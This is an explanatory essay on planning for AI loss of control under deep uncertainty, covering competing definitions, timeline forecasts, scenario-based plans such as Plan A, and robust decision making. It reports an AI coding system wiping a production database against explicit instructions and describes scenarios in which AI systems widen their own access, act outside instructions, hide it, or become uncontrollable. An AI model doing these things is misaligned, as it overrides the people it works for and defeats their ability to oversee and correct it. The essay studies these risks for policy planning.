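# Planning for AI loss of control under deep uncertainty

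## What deep uncertainty is, and how it applies to losing control of AI

Loss of control of AI is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems. It may happen suddenly or gradually. Lawmakers have begun to treat it as something to prepare for. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) cites a Californian statute, a US Senate bill and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, all of which deal with it. Planning for it is difficult because experts disagree about how people would lose control, when, and how likely this is, and there is no series of past cases from which to estimate the odds.

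Analysts call this condition deep uncertainty. Since the 1980s they have developed methods for handling it, known as decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU), first in defence planning and later in climate adaptation. There are four competing views on how to plan in such conditions. A government or company can plan for the future it thinks most likely. It can look for measures that do tolerably well in many futures. It can start with modest measures and decide in advance which observations will make it change course. Or it can take costly precautions now because it believes no usable warning will come.

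Few works explicitly apply DMDU to AI, and most of those are proposals. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) treats AI regulation as a problem of deep uncertainty and calls for the capacity to act early and at scale. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues for policy that stays sound across several plausible AI futures. Most evidence on how well such planning works in practice comes from other fields.

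### Ordinary risk and deep uncertainty

A family buying a house faces both ordinary risk and deep uncertainty. Fire is an ordinary risk. The insurer has records of how many similar houses burn each year, everyone agrees on what fire does to a house, and the loss is a sum of money, so the insurer can calculate the price of a policy. Whether the town will be a good place to live in thirty years is deeply uncertain. One parent thinks that depends on the town's largest employer, while the other thinks it depends on the schools, and neither can give odds that the other would have to accept. Even if they knew how things would turn out, they might disagree on whether a short commute matters more than living near the grandparents.

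The parents' three disagreements match the definition in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a short guide from RAND, the American research institute where much of this work began. Uncertainty is deep when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the model (what drives what in the system), the probabilities (how likely the outcomes are) or the values (how to weigh one outcome against another). Disagreement alone is enough, because even if each parent feels quite certain, the household has no shared odds to plan with.

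The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in southern California, faced the same condition on a larger scale. Because the climate was warming, the agency couldn't get the odds of a dry year from its rainfall records, as it could have in a stable climate. It had to plan as far as 2030 without settled answers on how much rain would fall, how much of it would sink into the aquifers, or what imported water would cost. It also couldn't use records to determine how much current customers should pay to spare later ones a shortage.

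### Predict-then-act and its two failures

Planners usually start with a forecast. They combine the evidence into a best estimate of the future, then choose the action that does best if the estimate holds. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls this "predict-then-act". The estimate may be a single scenario or a full set of probabilities, but either way the parties have to accept it before they can compare plans. The paper grants that predict-then-act works where forecasts are accurate and uncontroversial, and Lempert and Miro's *Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty (DMDU)* also recommends it for small uncertainties. For example, it is all an insurer needs to price fire cover.

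When a plan depends on a forecast, deep uncertainty often leads to gridlock, because the parties argue about the forecast and never choose a policy. Suppose one official expects human-level AI in 2028 and a colleague expects it in 2047. If the plan must follow from the date, they have to agree on the date first, and they can't. Yet both might readily agree that AI companies should keep logs of what their systems do. Basing a policy on a forecast also helps its opponents, since it is easier to cast doubt on a prediction than to show that the policy based on it is bad.

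Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sees the same danger in AI governance and cites experiments in which players contribute to a common fund to avert a simulated climate catastrophe. When players did not know where the threshold for catastrophe was, or how much damage crossing it would do, contributions collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Corporate decisions differ greatly from a game, but AI companies are in a similar position. They hold different beliefs about where the danger begins and know little about what their rivals would do about it.

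The other failure is overconfidence. In 2005 the Inland Empire agency adopted a plan to raise its use of groundwater by 75 percent and of recycled water by 600 percent, without accounting for climate change. Two years later RAND ran the plan through a computer model under 200 different sets of assumptions. In 120 of them, the total cost, including shortages, was at least 20 percent above the agency's best estimate. This is a count of the sets of assumptions that break the plan, not a 60 percent chance of failure. The bad cases combined less rain, less of it reaching the aquifers, and a larger climate effect on imported water than expected. The plan would have done reasonably well if only one or two of these had happened.

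A single convenient assumption can do similar damage. When Congress debated in 2007 whether to renew federal terrorism insurance, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had no way to represent uncertainty about what future Congresses would do, so they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. They concluded that the programme would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied that assumption along with sixteen others and found that almost any other level of compensation reversed the conclusion. Both cases are RAND's accounts of its own projects, and they illustrate the failure clearly without showing how common it is.

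The alternatives came out of defence planning. In the early 1980s, RAND analysts ran elaborate combat simulations to advise on weapons and strategy. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, a British task force spent weeks sailing south, and colleagues who distrusted the simulations challenged the modellers to forecast the fighting. The modellers declined, saying that their models gave insight, not predictions. This raised the question of how a model could be useful if it couldn't predict. One answer was to run it many times to find the conditions under which a plan fails, an approach that grew into robust decision making (RDM). After the Cold War, RAND developed a method for the US Army for listing the assumptions a plan would fail without and monitoring for signs that they no longer held. These ideas then found their widest use in climate adaptation, because reservoirs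 and flood barriers last for decades and the projections for those decades diverge. Water planners, notably in the Netherlands, added maps of successive measures with conditions for moving from one to the next. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, edited by Marchau, Walker and colleagues, covers the main approaches and the obstacles to using them.

### Two definitions of losing control

A planner has to know what the plan is meant to prevent, and on AI even this is in dispute. Stix and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, went through 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four existing definitions of loss of control. Only 12 had enough detail for an estimate of economic damage. They placed these 12 on two scales, severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt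 the harm), and drew three bands:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Its upper limit is damage of about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a US government assessment of national risks.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

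The bands are useful for telling a mishap from a disaster, though Stix and colleagues present them as approximate. But the scenarios contained so little about persistence that they used the same dollar figure for both scales. No scenario can therefore be rated as mild in its damage but hard to reverse, which is a weakness for planning. They also left human disempowerment out of scope because it is so uncertain. For both reasons, the bands don't capture a slow erosion of control.

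*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts with the people who have control to lose. It defines control as the ability to set and reliably achieve goals that are plausibly attainable but would not come about anyway. This requires four things, and some control is lost when any of them fails. A person or organisation must be able to set and revise goals, have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and have enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbs its plans (requisite variety, a term from cybernetics). The goals of its parts must also fit the goals of the whole.

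On this view, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. A court that receives more AI-generated fake evidence than it can examine has lost part of its ability to reach sound verdicts, even if every AI system involved did what its user asked. Stix and colleagues would look for an event and estimate the damage, whereas Chin and colleagues would ask who can no longer do what, and at what level.

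The definitions diverge widely on an incident in which an AI coding system wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The EU's code of practice refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and Stix and colleagues think this wording arguably covers such behaviour. The incident falls outside the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by a large panel of experts, which requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", because the company plainly had one. On the Apollo scale, the incident would count as a deviation at most. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, the company lost some control at a low level, but humanity lost none.

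The newer definition is broad, and the paper proposing it accepts that the potential for losing control in this sense has existed for a long time. If control is always slipping somewhere, a government can't use the definition alone to decide when to worry. The Apollo bands are better suited to planning emergency responses, while the four requirements are more useful for noticing erosion, since each suggests something to look at. Choosing between them is partly a value judgment about how much it matters that people keep deciding things for themselves when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

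### An abrupt course and a gradual one

Stix and colleagues describe a long build-up that ends suddenly. Competitive pressure leads companies and governments to place capable AI systems in critical infrastructure, the military or AI research itself, and to give them wider permissions. Eventually at least one system has enough capability and access that a single fault could set off a bounded or strict loss of control. They call this a "state of vulnerability". The fault might be an ordinary malfunction or misalignment, meaning that the system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Apollo Research's own summary of the work describes a second route to the same state, in which an AI system exploits weaknesses to extend its access.

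A planner watching this course would see very little harm until serious harm occurred. The incident record might even improve as products matured. Meanwhile, the permissions each system holds, the places it holds them, and the number of people who would have to act to withdraw them would change. Even a list of these permissions would be incomplete if a system had widened its own access without anyone noticing.

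The gradual course has no such day. Chin and colleagues summarise an account by Kulveit and colleagues (2025) in which the economy, culture and the state each drift away from human preferences because incentives favour handing work to AI, until people can no longer "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". A planner would see many signs of this, nearly all of them ambiguous. For example, staff might stop practising a skill that software now supplies, a firm might cut the people who could have taken the work back, or an agency might come to rely on AI to sort the reports it receives. Each step has an innocent explanation, and many save money. Sensing is also part of control in Chin and colleagues' account, so if officials learn about the world through AI systems, their means of detecting the erosion of control erode too.

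An emergency shutdown procedure would help against the abrupt course but do little against the gradual one, because there would be no clear moment to use it. The two could also happen together, as growing dependence on AI makes it harder to refuse the next permission. Nobody has shown which course is more likely. This is disagreement about the model, the first of the three parts of deep uncertainty, and it arises even before any question of timing.

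### How fast, and who says so

The dates are also uncertain. Most forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the forecasting methods for RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report drafted mostly by language models and directed and checked by researchers. The report found that forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power centred on the 2030s. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years.

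Newer forecasts still disagree. In July 2026 the forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, gave August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a more demanding version. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported a median date for AGI of 2050 from its expert panel and 2047 from forecasters with strong track records. Both medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The institute has also warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

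Some of this spread comes from differences in definitions and question wording. The institute's AGI must beat nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a higher bar than Metaculus's weaker definition, and Sarma and colleagues note that rephrasing a survey question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. But they also report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They trace the disagreement to whether present methods will keep scaling, how quickly the economy will adopt AI, and how suddenly capabilities will improve, none of which another survey would settle.

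Measured trends look firmer. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates fall between the two. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave a doubling time of roughly four months.

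The difference compounds. If *H* is the horizon today and *D* the doubling time, the horizon reaches a target *T* after *D* × log₂(*T*/*H*). METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and measured a horizon of at least 16 hours. From 16 hours, reaching a working month (167 hours) takes about 3.4 doublings, and reaching a working year (2,000 hours) takes about 7.

| Doubling time | Source of the reading | Working month | Working year |
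|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, trend since 2024 | early 2027 | late 2027 |
| About 4 months | UK AI Security Institute; Anthropic | spring 2027 | mid-2028 |
| 196 days | METR, trend since 2019 | early 2028 | end of 2029 |

These dates are calculated by assuming that one of the trends continues unbroken, so they are not forecasts, and the measurements they start from are poor. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in June it described its figures for a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as not robust. A correction METR made in March had already cut recent models' values by up to a fifth, which would lengthen the 89 days somewhat. A planner therefore has three defensible rates, which put the working year at dates up to two years apart, and METR's current tasks can't reliably measure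 the most capable models.

### Why task length is not a measure of control

The time horizons in the table measure whether a model can finish a job that someone has set it, not whether it follows its instructions along the way or whether people could stop it if it didn't. A longer horizon is compatible with any answer to those two questions, so the table isn't a countdown to loss of control.

Stix and colleagues give a practical reason to keep the two apart. They set capability aside because too little is known about how it leads to loss of control, and focus instead on where people deploy a system, what it can access there, and what they have authorised it to do. A model that can work alone for a month, but is only allowed to read a set of files and has someone checking its output, may pose less danger than a much weaker one with write access to a live database. Wiping the database in the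 earlier example did not require a long horizon. People's ability to correct an AI can also decline without the AI improving. For example, an organisation loses some of that ability if it dismisses the staff who understand the process the AI runs.

Task length still affects control because of how people respond to it. A system that works for longer between reports takes more steps that nobody reviews, and the more useful it is, the stronger the case for giving it wider access. How much task length affects control depends on decisions that companies and governments have yet to make, and the doubling time of task length doesn't predict those decisions.

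## The case for planning around one expected scenario

The strongest argument for planning around a single scenario is that nobody can work out more than one course of events in detail at a time. How much access AI systems get, and who checks their work, depends on how companies and governments respond to one another, so a plan has to specify who acts, in what order and with how much time in between. A treaty on AI, for instance, needs a partner with reasons to sign and inspectors with working equipment on the day it takes effect. A planner who tries to allow for every possible future can easily overlook that nobody has built the equipment.

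Planners can use a scenario this way without first agreeing on the odds, so they avoid some of the gridlock that predict-then-act causes. One group publishes its best guess, and anyone who disagrees can point to the step they don't believe or write a different scenario. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has taken this approach furthest, publishing a forecast in 2025 and a recommended policy in 2026.

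### Four ways of using a single future

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave their best guess of the future, in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by the end of 2027. Planning around such a scenario means planning for the most likely future, which can still be improbable. Lifland, a co-author, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had aimed for the most likely outcome on the main points and then added details they knew were unlikely. A scenario with ten independent steps, each 80 percent likely, has only about an 11 percent chance of coming true in full.

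Planning for the median date is different from planning for the most likely one. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 16 percent in 2028, 12 percent in 2029 and 8 percent in 2030, and spreads the rest thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2030. Neither is a safe deadline. A plan that works only if AGI arrives in 2027 has an 80 percent chance of failing, and a safeguard finished exactly on the median date has a 50 percent chance of being too late. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers compared the group's old most likely year with its new median, which made the change in its forecast look larger than it was.

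A researcher or funder may also plan around a particular future because work done now would matter most there. Suppose transformative AI has a 20 percent chance of arriving within three years. Suppose also that a year's work would cut the risk of disaster by five percentage points in that case, but by only one point if AI comes later, because many others will have time to do the same work. The early case then contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1 point to the expected reduction in risk, and the late case contributes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so it makes sense to work on the early case even though it is less likely. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. If the work cut the risk by three points in the early case instead of five, it would make more sense to work on the late case. The argument also suits a single funder better than a government, which is responsible for the late case too,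 and it weakens as more people work on the early one.

Finally, a planner can use a story purely to test whether a policy would do what its supporters expect. The story only has to be plausible for this purpose.

### Nearcasting

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was trying to decide what to fund, even though an action that helped under one theory of AI's future could do harm under another. He proposed asking what people should do if transformative AI, AI that could dramatically speed up science and technology, arrived in a world otherwise much like the present one. He called this "nearcasting", after the election "nowcasts" that estimate who would win if people voted today.

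Karnofsky's example was an imaginary company, Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within about a year. They use methods like those of 2022, rewarding a model for behaviour that people rate highly, and they understand little of what happens inside it. Magma can also delay a release by 6 to 24 months for safety without worrying that a competitor will release a similar but less safe system first. Fixing these assumptions let him ask which precautions the company should take before release.

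He thought a near future was easier to picture than a distant one. He also argued that planning for it offers more leverage, because if transformative AI comes soon, the world will resemble today's, there will be little time to react, and few people will have prepared. His more original claim was that someone who repeats the exercise as the world changes can compare the answers and learn why they changed. He suspected that this would teach more than refining a best guess about AI thirty years away. He didn't rate this feedback highly, and recommended it mainly because strategists have so little feedback of any kind.

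Karnofsky's main reservation was that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and that most impressive knowledge has come from observation and experiment. He expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects later. But he thought the evidence against such reasoning was weaker than critics claimed, and that too few people were attempting it.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that the best Chinese models were about four months behind the American frontier on one index of capabilities, but said the true gap was probably larger. If four months is right, Magma could not count on even the shortest delay Karnofsky assumed for it, unless its rivals were equally cautious. A planner who repeated the exercise in 2026 would have to ask what a company could achieve in a much shorter pause. Karnofsky hoped for this kind of correction, and a vaguer scenario would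 not have led to it.

### Scenario scrutiny

In 2025 the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* set out a procedure for using stories to test policies. A policy's supporter writes a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. The writer then asks "what if" questions, such as what happens if aligning AI is much harder than expected, or if the head of the leading company secretly wants to be a dictator, and revises the policy wherever its success stops being plausible. If nobody can write a plausible success story for a policy, that is a strong reason to doubt it, though one good story isn't enough to justify adopting it.

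Some proposals turn out to have little content. A supporter of "democratic, multinational development" of AGI, for example, may be unable to describe any events that would count as carrying it out. Others stop too early. A plan to beat China to AGI doesn't specify what the government should do in the year before China catches up. The group also caught a mistake of its own. In a draft scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause before AI could outperform the best programmers, but much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist. The group added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and changed its policy priorities as a result.

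The group's test of AI liability is the clearest example of the method. Supporters of strict liability want developers to pay for the harm their systems cause, so that they have a reason to be careful. The test places this law in the *AI 2027* scenario, where the leading American company, OpenBrain, is using a system called Agent-4 to speed up its research fiftyfold and isn't sure that Agent-4 is aligned. A Chinese rival is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it continues, but it gives up its lead if it shuts the system down. The law may have stopped some risky public releases earlier, but the threat of a lawsuit does little to change this choice, because if OpenBrain loses control, there may be no court left that can make it pay.

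The test shows that liability would not solve a fast race between companies that keep their best systems in-house. It is much less informative about the gradual course, in which courts still function and a company that expects to pay if its AI wipes a database has a reason to restrict what the AI can access. The AI Futures Project accepts that someone worried mainly about malicious use could reject its story, and that a modest measure can be worthwhile without saving the world. For such measures, it suggests asking how much the default story would have to change before the measure made a difference.

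One reader objected to the equilibrium question because leaders often act on ego or whim, and cited American tariffs and export controls. The procedure allows for such acts if the writer states the reason, but it gives no way to tell which ones to expect. Although the group is the leading advocate of planning around a single scenario, it considers anchoring perhaps the biggest danger of doing so. People tend to rate events they can easily imagine as more likely, so months spent on one story can make it seem more probable than it is. The group therefore recommends policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds.

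### How Plan A turns a story into a recommendation

The AI Futures Project released a scenario on 9 July 2026 that delays superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group's *AI 2040* announcement describes "Plan A" as "a recommendation, not a prediction"; without the plan, superintelligence arrives in the story in 2030. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and wrote part of the new scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the story starts on much the same path as *AI 2027*. The writers then stipulate that the United States chooses wisely, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it benefits from doing so. A measure therefore has to work even when other countries try to get around it.

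The plan centres on a deal with China. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can inspect. The team estimates that the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. In the early 2030s the two countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. In the middle of the decade they hold it at roughly the level of the best human experts and use AI systems at that level, under heavy guard, to work out how to align more powerful ones. If this succeeds, around 2040 they hand some powers over to AI and then allow superintelligence.

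The scenario also determines the length of the delay. Alexander notes that arms control treaties tend to collapse after a few years or decades. A government that hid the missing 1.5 percent of chips might build something decisive with them after a little over a decade, and cheating gets easier as chips and algorithms improve. The plan therefore has to finish within a decade or two. The team says it would recommend a slower or faster pace if its estimates changed. Alexander presents the plan as a minimum standard for other proposals, so someone who proposes a ban on data centres or a retraining programme should be able to say where it leads and whether that outcome is at least as good.

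The document also sketches other courses, which Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* summarises as sabotaging China's efforts, using some of the American lead for safety, racing at full speed, and halting AI development indefinitely. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, a member of the team said that the indefinite halt "might even be better than Plan A". A detailed story can show that a plan is coherent, but it can't by itself show that the plan is better than a less detailed alternative.

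### A plan that passes one story and fails the next

The most important reply is that if the deal collapsed, AI could advance much faster than it could have before the deal. Plan A slows progress in software but lets computing power keep growing, because large models with readable reasoning are probably easier to oversee than smaller, more opaque ones. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. The first hundredfold increase would therefore make it about 25 times faster, and both together about 625 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and less than a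 day if it failed in 2040.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the plan. If an uncontrolled explosion was coming anyway and would almost certainly kill everyone, which Plan A treats as likely, making it faster does little extra harm. But a reasonable person might instead expect that a shortage of computing power would prevent any explosion, and that the risk of extinction is 10 percent. In that case, Plan A would remove the obstacle, and its failure could leave the world much worse off than if nobody had tried it.

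Plan A includes a deterrent against this danger, in which each country keeps its data centres where the other can destroy them. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. To punish an American breach, China would have to accept losing its own data centres in return, and eventually chip factories and robots that make up most of the physical economy. Forethought is sympathetic to Plan A overall and unsure which kind of growth is safer. It leans towards holding computing power down at first, because governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already built.

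Others questioned the politics. One reader of the announcement argued that it assumes leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view of the race with China by about 2028, and that it leaves out the possibility of the US government taking over the companies. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objected that the plan discusses at length how to make computing power visible but provides no procedures for joint decisions. One of the plan's writers replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that even a loose arrangement would be a significant improvement. That is a fair defence of a first draft, but by the group's own standard the plan should next explain how two distrustful governments would agree on each rise of the ceiling.

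Someone might also discover how to train very capable AI on modest hardware. Inspecting large data centres would then achieve little, and the plan would have helped to spread the discovery, since it makes AI research public. One of the team answered that restricting what researchers may tell each other would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, defended scenario writing more generally, arguing that some unlikely things always happen, so a scenario without any would be even less likely. That justifies including improbable details, but it doesn't address the cases above, where a change in one major assumption turns a good plan into a bad one.

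### How far the dates moved

A plan built around an expected date also has to cope when that date changes. Kokotajlo's forecasts are unusually well documented, but they refer to different milestones. His group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An "Automated Coder" exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" exists when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. The dates below are his medians, except the last, which is his team's forecast of when the milestone will probably arrive.

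| Stated in | AGI | Automated Coder | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2027 | | |
| April 2025 | 2028 | | |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | late 2029 | |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | mid-2028 | |
| August 2026 | | | end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | | | during 2027 |

His AGI date moved more than three years later in a single year, then about a year and a half earlier in three months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributed the move earlier mainly to faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete. The November revision followed an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published that revision quickly in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) and warned of possible modelling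 errors, though they thought these were unlikely to overturn the conclusion. Since August the group has also assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so its latest dates are not fully comparable with some earlier ones.

Kokotajlo was not the only forecaster to revise his estimates. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, another forecaster roughly doubled their estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15 percent to a little under 30. People who share a model can still disagree. In January 2026, Lifland's AGI median was about four years later than Kokotajlo's. A discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog attributed much of their disagreement about the Automated Coder to "vibes" outside the model's explicit settings.

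Such revisions most affect the parts of a plan with a long lead time, the time between deciding to act and the action taking effect. Alexander estimates that the technology for checking a US–China deal would take one to two years to get ready. To have it before a Superhuman AI Researcher exists, a government would have to start work between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027 under Kokotajlo's August forecast. Under his November forecast, a two-year programme should have started in 2025, and a one-year programme would have to start during 2026. A government that had scheduled its work by the August forecast would have to fall back on a rough interim agreement and improve the checks later. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a sympathetic reply, points out that Plan A's story also begins with a hurried deal of this sort. The government would also have to reschedule new legislation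 and the training of inspectors. Recording what AI systems do, limiting their access and keeping track of chips would make sense on any of these dates.

### Whether updating a scenario is itself adaptation

Defenders of the single scenario can answer that planners are supposed to revise it as they go. Kokotajlo describes a routine of writing a detailed forecast, waiting, comparing it with events and adjusting. Because *AI 2027* contained many specific predictions, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) could estimate that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the story's pace. At that rate, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence that the story places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August, with more data, the group put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. It also recorded that China hadn't merged its AI projects, which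 the story said would happen by mid-2026, and that one survey showed no rise in how much AI mattered to the public, another miss for the story.

This is a strength, because vague forecasts are hard to prove wrong and few forecasters publish their mistakes so readily. But measuring pace is only useful if events are following the scenario's path, whether faster or slower. A gradual loss of control with no intelligence explosion wouldn't be a slow version of *AI 2027*. More data may not narrow the range of dates either. A member of the AI Futures Project wrote on its blog that they expected a year of new evidence to reduce the uncertainty on average, but that the uncertainty could easily grow, particularly if progress was slower than expected.

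Governments also can't change their plans as easily as forecasters can change their minds. A government that had adjusted its plans to each of Kokotajlo's medians would have relaxed in late 2025 and hurried again the following spring. It can benefit from a revised scenario only if it has kept another course of action available. Plan A shows how hard this can be. If its backers learned in 2035 that they could not detect cheating quickly enough, they could rewrite the scenario in weeks, but the chips and the factories that made them would already exist.

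## The case for strategies that hold across many futures

Forethought found Plan A's main weakness by changing one assumption in the finished plan, that the deal would hold. Supporters of robustness would look for such weaknesses systematically, before anyone has built the chips. They call a strategy robust if it does well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures, even if it isn't the best strategy in any of them.

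An official who expects human-level AI in 2028 and one who expects it in 2047 can both support a robust strategy if they have seen it hold up in either case. Such a strategy usually performs somewhat worse in the expected scenario than one designed for it, so if that scenario comes true, the robust strategy will look like a waste of money.

Robust decision making (RDM) is a procedure for finding these strategies. Lempert and colleagues describe it as running the usual analysis backward. Analysts start with a plan, often one already under consideration, and use a computer model to search for futures in which it would fail. Nobody has to estimate how likely those futures are until late in the process, if at all.

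### Framing the decision

Decision-makers and the people affected by the decision first sort what they know into four lists. Uncertainties are factors that affect the outcome but that the decision-makers can't control. Levers are the actions they can take. Relationships, usually equations or a simulation, connect the uncertainties and levers to results. Measures are the results that people care about.

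For a government worried about losing control of AI, the uncertainties might include how quickly AI systems take on longer tasks, how often they act outside their instructions, whether they hide it, and how soon firms dismiss the staff who could take over the work. Its policy levers might include limits on what AI systems can access, compulsory human review, shutdown drills and a duty to keep trained staff. It could measure how many harmful actions nobody caught, how long it takes to stop a system, what share of essential services people could still run without AI, and what the precautions cost. The number of accidents would be a poor measure on its own, because accidents could stay rare while people gradually lost the ability to take over.

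The relationships are much harder to write down. A small example, with invented numbers, is enough to show how the rest of the method works. Suppose a company lets AI agents make changes to its live systems and employs enough people to review 10,000 changes a year. It doesn't know three things:

- how many changes the agents will make in a year (10,000, 30,000 or 100,000)
- how many in every 10,000 will be harmful (1, 5 or 20)
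- what share of harmful changes the reviewers will recognise when they see them (50, 70 or 90 percent)

The company wants no more than 12 harmful changes a year, or one a month, to get through. If *N* is the number of changes, *e* the fraction that are harmful and *d* the share that reviewers recognise, the number that get through is

*U* = *e* × (*N* − 10,000 × *d*)

If the agents make 30,000 changes and 5 in 10,000 are harmful, they make 15 harmful changes. Reviewers see a third of these, or 5, and if they recognise 70 percent of those, they stop 3.5 on average. The other 11.5 get through, so the company just meets its goal.

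### Running the plan in many futures

Three unknowns with three possible values each make 27 futures. The company's plan meets the goal in 17 of them and fails in 10.

Real studies have too many unknowns to try every combination. Ten unknowns with three values each would make 59,049 futures, and most unknowns can take any value in a range. Analysts therefore sample several hundred or several thousand futures, spread as evenly as possible over the ranges. They spread the sample evenly to avoid missing combinations that would make the plan fail, not because they think every value is equally likely.

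Analysts still have to choose a range for each uncertain input, which can take a lot of work. An early RAND study of climate policy used a model with 30 such inputs. The study compared four strategies: a carbon tax, subsidies for low-emission technology, both together, and neither. The model simulated many separate producers, each choosing between energy technologies with imperfect information and learning from others who had already switched.

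The analysts took a range for each input from published economic estimates. They then kept only futures in which the model reproduced economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000, and in which new technology spread no faster than it ever had. A search algorithm picked out 1,611 futures that differed from one another as much as these limits allowed. Their emissions for the middle of this century still differed by up to a factor of ten.

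A forecaster would have had to pick one of these futures, or assign odds to them, and fifty years of data couldn't have settled the choice. Comparing strategies was still useful because it showed that the combination of tax and subsidy held up best. It did well in the most futures, and its largest regret was the smallest of any strategy's. Regret is how far a strategy falls short of the best one available in the same future.

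### Finding where the plan fails

A minister can do little with a list of several thousand successes and failures, so scenario discovery reduces it to a short description of the conditions under which the plan fails. The usual tool is an algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. It starts with a box that contains every future and repeatedly trims a thin slice off one of its sides, each time choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest proportion of failures in the box. The method is called "patient" because each cut is small, which limits the damage from a poor one.

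Two numbers describe each box. Coverage is the share of all the plan's failures that lie inside the box. Density is the share of futures inside the box that are failures. In the company's case the trimming goes like this:

| Futures left in the box | Number | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | 10 | 100% | 37% |
| At least 30,000 changes | 18 | 10 | 100% | 56% |
| At least 30,000 changes, at least 5 in 10,000 harmful | 12 | 10 | 100% | 83% |
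| 100,000 changes, at least 5 in 10,000 harmful | 6 | 6 | 60% | 100% |

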